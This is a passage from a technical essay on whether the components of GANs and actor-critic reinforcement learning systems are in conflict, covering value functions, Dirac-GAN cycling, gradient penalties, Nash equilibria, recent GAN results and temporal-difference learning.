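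Players with a common goal can still interfere with one another, as noted in a footnote in the paper. Take the toy network from earlier, which multiplies an input of 2 by $w$ and then by $v$ and should output 6. At $w = v = 1$ the loss is 16, and a step size of 0.1 would move each weight to 2.6. If either weight moved alone, the output would be 5.2 and the loss would fall to 0.64. If both move, the output is 13.52 and the loss rises to about 57. The smaller step size of 0.01 used earlier avoids the problem because the interference grows with the square of the step size.

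Gradient descent that starts at $w = v = 0$ never leaves, whatever the step size. The output there is 0 and the loss is 36, and changing either weight alone has no effect because the other is still zero. This point is a Nash equilibrium between two players with identical payoffs, even though both would gain if both weights increased together.

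## Do the generator and discriminator of a GAN really conflict?

The original GAN resembles the opposed pair, with neural networks in place of single numbers. The discriminator's updates raise a measure of how well the discriminator is doing, and the generator's updates lower it. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. But it also proves that against a perfect discriminator, the generator is just minimising a measure of how much its output differs from real data, which sounds like ordinary training on a single loss. We therefore have to look for the conflict in what happens when neither network is perfect.

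### One training round

The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, called noise, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the training data. The quantity they contest is the value function:

$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over real images in the first term and over noise in the second. Neither term can exceed zero, and $V$ gets close to zero only if the discriminator is confident and correct about nearly every image. If the discriminator always outputs 1/2, $V$ is $-\log 4$, or about −1.39.

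A training round starts with a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. The discriminator scores both and takes a gradient step that raises $V$, while the generator's parameters stay fixed. The discriminator can repeat this process several times per round, but Goodfellow and colleagues did it once, which takes the least computation. The generator then produces a fresh batch from new noise, and the discriminator scores it. Backpropagation runs from those scores through the discriminator and into the generator, but only the generator's parameters change, in the direction that lowers $V$. The generator never receives a real image, so it learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradient.

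Suppose the discriminator scores one real image 0.8 and one generated image 0.3. Together these scores contribute $\log 0.8 + \log 0.7 \approx -0.58$ to $V$. If a discriminator step changes the scores to 0.85 and 0.25, the contribution rises to −0.45. If the generator's step then raises its image's score from 0.25 to 0.35, the contribution drops to −0.59, slightly below its starting value.

### The perfect discriminator

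Now hold the generator fixed and let the discriminator be any function at all. Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the probability density of image $x$ in the data and $p_g(x)$ its density in the generator's output. Each $x$ contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to $V$, and the discriminator can choose its answer for each $x$ separately. An expression of the form $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ has derivative $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$. The best discriminator is therefore

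$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Putting this back into $V$ leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator. If $m$ is the equal mixture of the two distributions, then $D^* = p_{\text{data}}/2m$ and $1 - D^* = p_g/2m$. The two factors of 1/2 contribute $-\log 4$, and the rest is

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g)$$

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{m(x)}\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\!\left[\log\frac{p_g(x)}{m(x)}\right]$$

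The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of $\log 2$ when they do not overlap.

For example, the data might be coin flips that are half heads and half tails, while the generator produces heads 80% of the time. The best discriminator then outputs $0.5/1.3 \approx 0.38$ for heads and $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.71$ for tails. The value is about −1.285, which is 0.101 above $-\log 4$, so the divergence is about 0.051. The divergence is zero only when the generator produces heads half the time, and the best discriminator then outputs 1/2 for both.

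Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the distribution $p_g$ converges to the data distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator step and training can adjust $p_g$ directly in small steps. In this idealised setting the generator is a single-loss system, and the discriminator measures its loss. The formula for a leader that anticipates its follower's response gives the same result. Its extra term includes the effect of the follower's parameter on the leader's loss as a factor. That effect is zero when the two losses are exact opposites and the follower is at its optimum. Unlike the firms in the market example, the generator therefore does no worse by treating its opponent as fixed, provided that the step is small.

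The scores are still opposed in this setting, because every fall in the divergence raises the lowest loss the discriminator can reach. But this opposition doesn't affect which distribution the generator moves toward. It matters once the discriminator is imperfect, since the generator then follows the gradient of a partly wrong score, and its own changes affect what the discriminator learns next. Real GANs are always in this position, because training the discriminator to its optimum in every round takes too much computation and a network's parameters can't produce every possible distribution.

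A perfect discriminator isn't always desirable. If the distributions of generated and real images don't overlap, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is $\log 2$ no matter how far apart they are, so its gradient gives the generator no direction to move in.

### The non-saturating loss

A milder form of this problem appears at the start of training, when generated images are poor and even a mediocre discriminator rejects them with confidence. For this reason, Goodfellow and colleagues recommended that the generator minimise $-\log D(G(z))$, known as the non-saturating loss, instead of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. Both losses fall as $D(G(z))$ rises, but their gradients differ in size. If $s$ is the discriminator's raw score before it becomes a probability, the original loss falls at a rate of $D(G(z))$ per unit of $s$, and the non-saturating loss falls at a rate of $1 - D(G(z))$. When the discriminator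 gives a generated image a 0.01 probability of being real, the non-saturating loss has a gradient 99 times as large, while at 0.5 the two gradients are equal.

With this change, the two losses no longer sum to zero. On a generated image that scores 0.5, the generator and the discriminator each have a loss of 0.69. On one that scores 0.01, the generator's loss is 4.61 and the discriminator's is 0.01, so the total rises from 1.39 to 4.62. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the zero-sum version as mostly of theoretical interest.

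It would be a mistake to infer that the non-saturating game is friendlier. For a single generated image, the cross-effect of the generator's update on the discriminator's loss is

$$\Delta L_D \approx \eta\, D(1-D)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta s\rVert^2$$

where $D$ is short for $D(G(z))$ and $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters. This is never negative. Whatever the generator gains on the image, the discriminator loses something on it, although not the same amount. (In a batch, different images can pull the generator's parameters in different directions, so the sign is guaranteed only for one image at a time.) Opposition doesn't require the losses to cancel.

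### One number with two signs

One could object that the original GAN does have a single loss, since both networks train on $V$. In one round of small steps, with $\psi$ for the discriminator's parameters, $V$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta V \approx -\eta \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2 + \eta \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial \psi_j}\right)^2$$

In a single-loss system, every parameter contributes a zero or negative term to the change in the loss, which was the mathematical argument for the single-loss premise. In a GAN, every discriminator parameter contributes a term with the opposite sign. The two networks are trained on one quantity, but that doesn't show they have one aim, any more than a single goal difference shows that two football teams do.

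The symmetry test gives the same result. The off-diagonal entries of the update field's matrix are the mixed derivatives of $V$ on one side of the diagonal and their negatives on the other, so the matrix is symmetric only if they are all zero. In that case, nothing the discriminator learned could affect the generator's gradient. Reversing the sign of the discriminator's update would make the matrix symmetric, but it would also train the discriminator to label real images as fake and fake ones as real, so the generator would learn nothing useful about the data.

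### Cycling in the Dirac-GAN

A GAN can go wrong with only two parameters. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) give an example in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* They call it the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which is concentrated at a single point. Every real data point is 0 and every generated one is $\theta$. The discriminator gives $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a high score now means "probably generated". The value is $f(\psi\theta) + f(0)$, with $f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$. The discriminator raises this value by changing $\psi$, and the generator lowers it by changing $\theta$.

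If training starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$, the discriminator learns a positive slope, since the generated point lies to the right of the real one, and this slope pushes the generator left. The slope keeps growing as long as $\theta$ is positive, so it is steepest when the generator reaches the correct answer, and the generator overshoots. By the time the discriminator has reversed its slope, the generator is far to the left of the real point.

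Near the origin this is the opposed pair with its gradients halved, and Mescheder and colleagues found that it behaves the same way. The parameters circle endlessly if the steps are infinitely small, spiral outward with simultaneous updates and follow stable cycles with alternating ones. Letting the two networks learn at different speeds didn't make the parameters converge either. With the non-saturating loss they do converge if the steps are infinitely small, but extremely slowly.

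They trace the failure to the discriminator's loss, which is the same for every slope when $\theta$ is exactly 0, because real and generated points then coincide. A discriminator with a steep slope therefore has no gradient towards a flat one, and its slope pushes the generator away from the right answer. The same can happen in large networks if the data lie on a thin surface inside a much larger space, as photographs probably do among all possible grids of pixels. Earlier work had proved that GANs converge near the equilibrium if the data spread through the whole space, and the Dirac-GAN shows that this condition is necessary.

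A gradient penalty closes the gap. The version now called $R_1$ adds to the discriminator's loss

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\left[\lVert \nabla_x D(x) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength. It charges the discriminator for any slope at real data points. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is $\gamma\psi^2/2$, and the matrix of the update field at the origin becomes

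$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\[0.5ex] -\tfrac12 & \gamma \end{pmatrix}$$

Without the penalty, $\gamma$ is zero and the parameters circle the origin. With a step size of 0.1, a $\gamma$ of 0.03 is enough to make them spiral inwards, and with a $\gamma$ of 1 they approach the origin without circling. The penalty acts like friction on a pendulum. It does not change the off-diagonal entries, so the networks' effects on each other's gradients are as opposed as before, but training converges.

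Mescheder and colleagues found that several popular remedies fail on the Dirac example. One is the Wasserstein GAN, which replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a measure of how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and this measure still has a gradient when the distributions don't overlap. The Wasserstein GAN converges if the discriminator trains to completion before every generator step, but not if it gets a fixed number of updates. The cycling therefore comes from the two networks adjusting to each other before either has finished training.

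### Mode collapse

In other GANs, training stabilizes but the generator leaves out much of the data. A generator trained on handwritten digits might produce excellent 1s and 7s but no other digits. Researchers call this mode collapse, a mode being a cluster in the data.

If the discriminator is frozen, the generator minimizes its loss by collapsing, which means producing only the image that the discriminator scores highest. The loss is an average over the generator's outputs, and nothing in it rewards variety. Variety helps only because the discriminator, once it updates, lowers its scores for whatever the generator produces too often. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that if the generator trains for too long without a discriminator update, it will map many different noise inputs to the same output, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". Such collapse is a case of exploitation, in which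 one component raises its own score by taking advantage of another component's errors.

How the discriminator scores images also affects what the generator learns. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard discriminator scores real and generated images separately. If a single boundary separates all the real images from all the generated ones, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its images just across the nearest part of that boundary. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) adds that discriminators tend to concentrate on regions where generated images are already close to real ones. Elsewhere the gradient can vanish, so the generator can't learn to produce the data there.

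Huang and colleagues use a relativistic loss, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2018. It compares each generated image with a real one:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,x}\left[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\right]$$

The discriminator raises this number and the generator lowers it, with $f$ as in the Dirac-GAN. A generated image now has to look as real as the real image paired with it, which keeps a boundary near every real image. Earlier theoretical work showed that this loss has no local minima in which the generator leaves out modes.

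They tested it on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. Training with only the $R_1$ penalty diverged early under both the standard and the relativistic loss. They then added $R_2$, the same penalty applied to generated images. The standard GAN became stable but produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds, while the relativistic GAN produced all of them. Apart from the penalties, the generator's and discriminator's losses are fully opposed in both GANs, so how much of the data the generator misses depends on more than the strength of that opposition.

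### Where training ends

Two groups tested trained GANs and found that they usually aren't at a Nash equilibrium, where neither network could lower its loss by changing alone. People usually describe a successful GAN as one that has reached such an equilibrium.

In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) directly tested whether trained GANs reach a Nash equilibrium. They trained three standard kinds of GAN on two datasets, handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator updates each, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. At a Nash equilibrium, this extra training couldn't have lowered the generator's loss. In all six experiments the loss fell quickly, and the images deteriorated badly at the same time.

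They also proved that some GANs have no Nash equilibrium. In one of their examples, the data are normally distributed and more spread out than anything the generator can produce. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 2, and the generator can shift its output but can't give it a standard deviation above 1. Its best position is centred on the data, with a standard deviation of 1. But the perfect discriminator then gives 0.33 to a point at the centre and 0.94 to a point 3 units away, where real data are far more common than generated data. If the discriminator stayed fixed, the generator would do better by moving its output as far as possible to one side. Once the generator has moved, the updated discriminator gives higher scores to the other side.

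A GAN can lack a Nash equilibrium when its generator can't match the data. If the generator can match the data, an equilibrium exists in which the discriminator gives every image the same score. But Farnia and Ozdaglar point out that the data in practice are a finite training set, so a generator that matched them exactly would only reproduce its training images. Engineers deliberately restrict generators in ways that prevent this. Even with such a restriction, a Wasserstein GAN has an equilibrium if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

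A pair with one parameter each shows how training can settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium. Let the generator lower, and the discriminator raise,

$$V = -\tfrac12 x^2 + 2xy - \tfrac32 y^2$$

where $x$ belongs to the generator and $y$ to the discriminator. If both take steps of size 0.1 from $(1,0)$, both parameters are within 0.001 of the origin after 100 steps. But with $y$ frozen at 0, the generator's loss is $-x^2/2$, which is highest at the origin. A generator that starts at 0.01 would then move to about 138 in 100 steps. What keeps $x$ at zero is that $y$ follows it. If the discriminator always moves to its best response, $y = 2x/3$, the value becomes $x^2/6$, and the generator does best at zero.

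Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that real GANs end at points of this sort. They trained GANs with the non-saturating loss and with a penalised Wasserstein loss on three datasets: a mixture of two normal distributions, handwritten digits, and small photographs (CIFAR-10). At the end of training they examined the curvature of each network's own loss and the matrix of the update field. The eigenvalues of this matrix indicate whether nearby parameters return to the point and whether they circle on the way. The circling that theorists had described in toy examples appeared with every combination of loss and dataset. Most of the end points were stable, but the generator was never at a minimum of its own loss. It was at a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

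They compare such a point to a ball that stays on a saddle only while the saddle rotates. Their generators still produced good images, and they question whether a GAN needs a Nash equilibrium. A few of the end points were unstable, though these gave images of similar quality. The researchers could compute only the largest eigenvalues, but a saddle needs only one clear direction of descent, so the missing eigenvalues can't overturn the main finding.

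Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a more suitable equilibrium, the proximal equilibrium, in which the generator cannot gain by changing, given that the discriminator may change slightly in response. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the penalty on that response. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that a very high penalty gives a Nash equilibrium, and a penalty of zero gives the equilibrium of a game in which the generator leads and the discriminator follows. When Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated their freezing experiment but let the discriminator respond in this way, the generator's objective barely changed and the images kept their quality.

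### Adversarial training since 2025

Most image generators are now diffusion models, which remove noise over many steps. GANs need only one step, but they had a reputation for being unstable and dependent on tricks. In January 2025, Huang and colleagues argued that this reputation was out of date. Their model, R3GAN, uses the relativistic loss with both gradient penalties. They prove that it converges if training starts close enough to the equilibrium and takes small enough steps, and that without the penalties the relativistic loss doesn't always converge.

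This doesn't contradict the studies of where GANs end up. The theorem concerns an equilibrium where the generator matches the data exactly, and the proof covers only its neighbourhood, so training that starts elsewhere can still fail. One penalty is enough for the theorem, but in the StackedMNIST experiment, training with $R_1$ alone diverged at every strength tried from 0.1 to 100. The researchers suggest that early in training, when the networks are far from any equilibrium, a penalty on real images does little to control the discriminator's slope at generated ones.

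R3GAN performs well in practice. The standard measure is FID, a distance between the statistics of real and generated images, where lower is better. On a dataset of faces, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading GAN from 2020. On ImageNet pictures 64 pixels wide, it reached 2.09 in one step, compared with 2.23 for a strong diffusion model that used 79 steps. The new loss accounts for only part of the improvement. In a shorter series of training runs on faces, Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's tricks, which worsened its FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered this to 11.65, and a modern network design lowered it to 7.05. The loss mainly helped by making training stable enough to change the design. R3GAN's images were still slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models, and its designers hadn't tested it on large pictures or on generating images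 from text. Other researchers have since adopted it. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it to generate images of embryos.

Adversarial losses are also used to make diffusion models faster. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, started from a diffusion model that took 25 steps. They first trained a copy to generate in one step with a squared-error loss, but the results were very blurry. They then trained this copy as a generator against a discriminator built from the same diffusion model, using real images and videos and the non-saturating loss. Each network had 8 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues believe the pair may be the largest GAN reported. The generator could produce two seconds of high-definition video in a single step.

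Human raters preferred the one-step videos to the 25-step originals on visual quality by 10 percentage points (the share of comparisons won minus the share lost). But they preferred the originals by 38 points on structural correctness, such as whether bodies and objects had the right shape.

Stability was the main difficulty here too. The $R_1$ penalty requires second derivatives, which the software for training very large networks didn't support. Lin and colleagues approximated it by adding a little noise to real images and penalising the discriminator if its score changed. Without this approximate penalty, the discriminator's loss quickly approached zero and the generator produced only coloured plates. Even with it, they stopped the image training after 350 generator updates, before quality began to decline, and the video training after 300.

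*SeedVR2* (2025) adapts this method to restore video in one step, using a similar pair of networks and changes to the loss intended to make training more stable. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several other methods that build on it, including one that generates video frame by frame fast enough for live streaming. Engineers keep using opposed losses, despite a good deal of trouble, because these losses sharpen images that a simpler loss leaves blurred.

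### Is there still conflict when training stops?

The two networks of a GAN are always in potential conflict, because each would produce a different result if it controlled both. With that control, the discriminator could make the generator produce blank images, which are easy to reject, and push $V$ up to nearly zero. The generator could instead make the discriminator accept every generated image, and $V$ would fall without limit.

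The generator and discriminator actually conflict in nearly every round of training, as each lowers its own loss by raising the other's. At the equilibrium that Goodfellow and colleagues describe, actual conflict has stopped and only potential conflict remains. The generator's output matches the data, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input, and both gradients are zero. Every generator has the same loss against a constant discriminator, so changing the generator would not lower its loss even if the discriminator were frozen.

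The end points that Berard and colleagues found are harder to classify. The gradients there are also close to zero, so the cross-effects almost vanish. But the generator could still lower its loss by moving in the right direction, and only the discriminator's next updates keep that gain from lasting. In an ordinary fly, fair meiosis similarly prevents the X chromosome from gaining at the expense of the Y. But meiosis restrains both chromosomes from outside, whereas the two networks in a GAN restrain each other, which is why freezing the discriminator ruined the generator in Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments. It seems best to call this potential conflict that continued training keeps from becoming actual. Some actual conflict remains, because each update uses a random batch of images, so the gradients are never exactly zero and the networks keep making small gains at each other's expense.

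Many GANs never get that far. Lin and colleagues stopped training theirs after a few hundred updates because further training made it worse, so its two networks were really in conflict until the last step. Once training stops, the generator's parameters no longer change, so the discriminator doesn't have to hold them in place. Engineers usually discard the discriminator then, and people make images or videos with the generator alone.

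## Are an actor and its critic opponents?

A discriminator does well when its generator does badly, but an actor's failure does not in itself lower its critic's loss. That loss measures how far the critic's predictions of reward are from the reward that follows, so it can be as low for a series of failures as for a series of successes. Even so, an actor and its critic do not share a loss, and training them together can cycle or diverge, as it can in a GAN. Whether they ever conflict depends on what each learns from the other.

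### The policy gradient and the temporal-difference error

A policy $\pi$ with parameters $\theta$ gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a|s)$ in each state $s$, meaning each situation the system can be in. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. In the late 1990s, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the gradient of the expected total reward $J$ is

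$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a|s)\, Q(s,a)$$

where $d(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. Changing a policy also changes which states it visits, but the formula has no term for this. That makes the gradient easy to estimate from ordinary experience, except that nobody knows $Q$.

One solution, used by an older algorithm called REINFORCE, is to replace $Q(s,a)$ with the total reward that followed the action. This is correct on average but noisy, because it credits each action with all the luck that came after it. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, also point out that such a method estimates a new gradient each time the policy changes, without building on what it learned before. A critic fixes this by keeping a running prediction $V(s)$ of the total reward to expect from each state.

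After each step, the critic compares its prediction with a slightly better informed one. If the system received reward $r$ and moved to state $s'$, the temporal-difference error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The first two terms are a new estimate of what $s$ was worth, made from one actual reward and the critic's own prediction of the rest. A positive $\delta$ means that the step went better than the critic predicted. The critic's loss is $\delta^2/2$, with a stop-gradient on the new estimate, and the actor's loss is $-J$. With $w$ for the critic's parameters, the two updates are

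$$w \leftarrow w + \eta_c\, \delta\, \nabla V_w(s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_a\, \delta\, \nabla \log \pi(a|s)$$

(Some systems let the actor and critic share layers, which makes one set of weights serve both losses. Here they are separate networks.)

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork. The critic values the fork at 4, the corridor on the right at 6 and the one on the left at 2. Turning right earns an immediate reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The actor has one parameter and turns right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 0.5 at $\theta = 0$. If the robot turns right, $\delta = 1 + 0.9 \times 6 - 4 = 2.4$. With a step size of 0.5, the critic raises its value for the fork from 4 to 5.2. For the actor, $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.5, so a step size of 0.1 moves $\theta$ to 0.12 and the probability of turning right to 0.53. If the robot turns left instead, $\delta$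 is −2.2 and $\nabla \log \pi$ is −0.5, which moves $\theta$ to 0.11, so the actor becomes more likely to turn right in both cases.

### An accurate critic

Suppose the critic is correct about the two corridors, so that turning right is worth 6.4 and turning left is worth 1.8. The true gradient of the expected reward is then $0.25 \times (6.4 - 1.8) = 1.15$. On average, the actor moves in the direction

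$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times (6.4 - V) \;+\; 0.5 \times (-0.5) \times (1.8 - V) = 1.15$$

where $V$ is the critic's value for the fork. This value cancels out, so even a wrong one does not mislead the actor on average. It does affect the noise. If $V$ were 0, the actor would move by 3.2 (times the step size) after a right turn and by −0.9 after a left turn. At the correct value of 4.1, it moves by 1.15 after either.

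The critic's errors about the corridors don't cancel. If it valued the left corridor at 8, turning left would seem to be worth 7.2, and the actor would learn to turn left. But as long as the critic is accurate where its errors wouldn't cancel, the actor learns to increase the true expected reward, as it would with unlimited data and no critic.

The actor can get the exact gradient even from a critic that predicts rewards incorrectly. Sutton and colleagues proved this for a critic that has reached the minimum of its squared error and is "compatible" with the actor, which roughly means that its features are the directions in which the actor's parameters can change its log-probabilities. At the fork, a compatible critic scores a right turn $0.5w$ and a left turn $-0.5w$. The best fit to 6.4 and 1.8 is $w = 4.6$, which gives scores of 2.3 and −2.3. Both are too low by 4.1, so the difference between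 them is right, and the actor's average update is again 1.15. Konda and Tsitsiklis, who independently found much the same result, describe it in terms of projection. The actor can only move in as many directions as it has parameters, so the critic needs to learn only the part of $Q$ relevant to those directions.

The actor does disturb the critic. If the critic starts at the correct value of 4.1 and the actor takes one step, the robot turns right with probability 0.529 and the value of the fork rises to 4.23, so the critic's unchanged estimate is 0.13 too low. To first order the cross-effect is still zero, because an accurate critic is at the minimum of its loss, where small changes hardly matter. The critic then adjusts to the new value, much as $y$ followed $x$ in the tracking pair.

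An actor and its critic could still conflict if either fully controlled the other. A critic that controlled the actor could make the robot stand still forever, because the absence of reward is very easy to predict. An actor that controlled the critic could make it predict enormous rewards, which is why engineers don't train critics on the actor's objective. But when the two have separate parameters and the critic is accurate, neither can shift the result to the other's disadvantage, so different losses alone don't produce actual conflict.

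Merging the actor's and critic's losses can produce a worse policy. Sutton and colleagues discuss VAPS, a family of methods that Leemon Baird and Andrew Moore proposed. VAPS also has separate parameters for the policy and the values, but it trains both on one measure that combines reward with the accuracy of the values. It doesn't converge to a locally optimal policy unless accuracy has zero weight, in which case it reduces to REINFORCE. Unlike a separate loss for the actor, the combined measure can favor a policy that earns less reward but is more predictable.

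In practice, many actors follow the gradient only approximately, even when the critic is good. The policy gradient theorem discounts each state's contribution according to how late the system reaches it, but most implementations omit this factor and discount only the rewards. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota (2019) shows that the resulting update is not the gradient of any objective, and gives an example in which it converges to the worst possible policy. This failure comes from the actor's update rule and would occur even with a perfect critic.

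### A critic without a fixed loss

The critic's update isn't the gradient of a fixed loss either. Suppose the robot goes from room 1 to room 2 and then stops, and the critic keeps a separate number for each room. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards on leaving them, the update field is $(V_1 - r_1 - \gamma V_2,\ V_2 - r_2)$ and its matrix is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\gamma \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

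The matrix isn't symmetric, and no positive rescaling makes it symmetric. The value of room 1 tracks the value of room 2 but not the reverse, so the critic contains a tracking pair of its own.

If the robot instead walked back and forth between the two rooms for ever, both off-diagonal entries would be $-\gamma$ and there would be a common loss. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) generalises this to linear critics, whose predictions are weighted sums of fixed features. The average update is exactly a gradient if the sequence of states is reversible, meaning it has the same statistics when run backwards. Otherwise the update has the same symmetric part as the gradient of a certain quadratic function, plus an antisymmetric part. The antisymmetric part pushes the parameters at right angles to the line towards the solution, so it doesn't interfere with the progress that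 the symmetric part makes.

*TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) describes temporal-difference learning as minimising a function that changes at every step. The critic treats its old predictions as fixed targets and adjusts its parameters to fit them, which changes the next targets. Many deep learning systems slow this down with a target network, a copy of the critic that supplies the targets and changes less often.

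This process can diverge. Asadi and colleagues analyse a classic example with two states and no rewards, so every correct value is zero. The first state leads to the second, which repeats with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise ends the episode. The critic has one parameter, $w$, and values the first state at $w$ and the second at $2w$. If training fits only the first state, each round replaces $w$ with $2\gamma w$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $w$ grows by 80% a round, because raising the prediction for the first state raises its target even more. Fitting the second state pulls $w$ back towards zero. If training gives both states equal weight, each round multiplies $w$ by $\gamma(6-4\epsilon)/5$. With $\gamma$ still at 0.9, this factor is 1.04 at $\epsilon = 0.05$, so the critic diverges, and 0.94 at $\epsilon = 0.2$, so it converges.

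A critic can diverge without an actor, as it does in this example, so instability in an actor-critic system is poor evidence of conflict between its components.

### Why the critic learns faster

An actor that changes quickly creates another difficulty, because its critic is always estimating the value of a policy that no longer exists, and the actor then uses these outdated estimates to change again. Konda and Tsitsiklis therefore keep both learning continuously but shrink the actor's steps faster than the critic's, so that the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's goes to zero. Eventually the actor changes so slowly relative to the critic that the critic's estimates can settle on the right values for the current policy, and the actor then follows an almost correct gradient.

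*On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, the later and longer version of Konda and Tsitsiklis's work, gives exact conditions on the step sizes. Each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that learning never stalls, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise dies out. For example, the critic's $k$th step could have size $k^{-0.6}$ and the actor's $k^{-0.9}$. After a million steps, the actor's steps are about a sixtieth the size of the critic's. The paper proves that, for linear critics that include the compatible features, the actor's true gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero if the critic learns from whole sequences of rewards. If the critic relies more on its own predictions, the paper guarantees only that the gradient becomes small. Neither result rules out a poor local optimum.

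The actor and critic need to learn at different speeds, but either can be the faster one. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) makes the actor faster instead of the critic. With a fast critic, the system imitates policy iteration, a classical method that evaluates a policy fully before improving it. With a fast actor, it imitates value iteration, in which the policy always picks the action that looks best and the values improve gradually. The paper proves that the reversed version also converges, and it performed about as well in experiments. In the Dirac-GAN, by contrast, training the two networks at different speeds did not make them converge.

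### A GAN as an actor-critic system

In both GANs and actor-critic systems, one component produces something, another evaluates it, and only the evaluator gets direct information from the world. In *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, Pfau and Vinyals (2016) build on this resemblance by constructing an actor-critic setting that works like a GAN. The actor's action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly shows either that image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real and 0 if it isn't. A critic that learns to predict this reward from the image therefore functions as a discriminator.

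The actor-critic setup needs a few adjustments to match a GAN exactly. The actor must not see which image the environment is about to show, or it could copy a real one. The critic must use the discriminator's loss instead of the usual squared error. The gradient that reaches the actor must be rescaled, and the actor must not learn from rounds in which the environment shows a real image.

Even then, a GAN differs importantly from ordinary reinforcement learning because the actor has no influence on the reward. The environment picks the real image half the time whatever the actor paints, so the expected reward is always 1/2 and the true policy gradient is zero. But the critic learns only which images are associated with reward, and it can't learn from examples that painting such an image wouldn't increase the reward. The actor follows the critic's gradient towards these images. Because the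 reward doesn't increase, the critic learns to give that direction a lower value, and the actor moves again.

When the coin-flipping generator produced too many heads, the best discriminator gave heads a score of 0.38 and tails 0.71. These scores are correct as predictions of whether a flip came from the data, but an actor that treats them as the values of its actions will switch to tails. If it produces only tails, the best discriminator gives tails 0.33 and heads 1. The expected reward was 1/2 throughout.

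Pfau and Vinyals remark that an actor and critic normally have complementary losses, and they attribute the rivalry in a GAN to its unusual environment, in which the actor's choices don't cause the reward. Almost the same pair of components can therefore be opponents in one environment and not in another. This means an accurate critic has to predict what would happen if the actor took an action. A critic that has only learned what tends to accompany reward can mislead the actor without making any errors on its own data.

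A discriminator also gains when its generator gets worse, whereas a critic benefits only from accuracy. (If rewards are noisy, the lowest error it can reach on individual outcomes depends on how unpredictable the policy's rewards are, but an erratic policy isn't always a bad one.)

The difference affects which training techniques work in both actor-critic systems and GANs. Many actor-critic systems train the critic on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Pfau and Vinyals tried keeping a similar store of old generated images for the discriminator, but their GANs failed to produce correct samples even from simple distributions.

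### How an actor exploits its critic

Real critics make errors, and an actor that looks for the highest predicted reward tends to find actions the critic overestimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly zero, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, so an actor that picks the action with the highest estimate will consistently pick one the critic overestimates, even though the individual estimates are unbiased.

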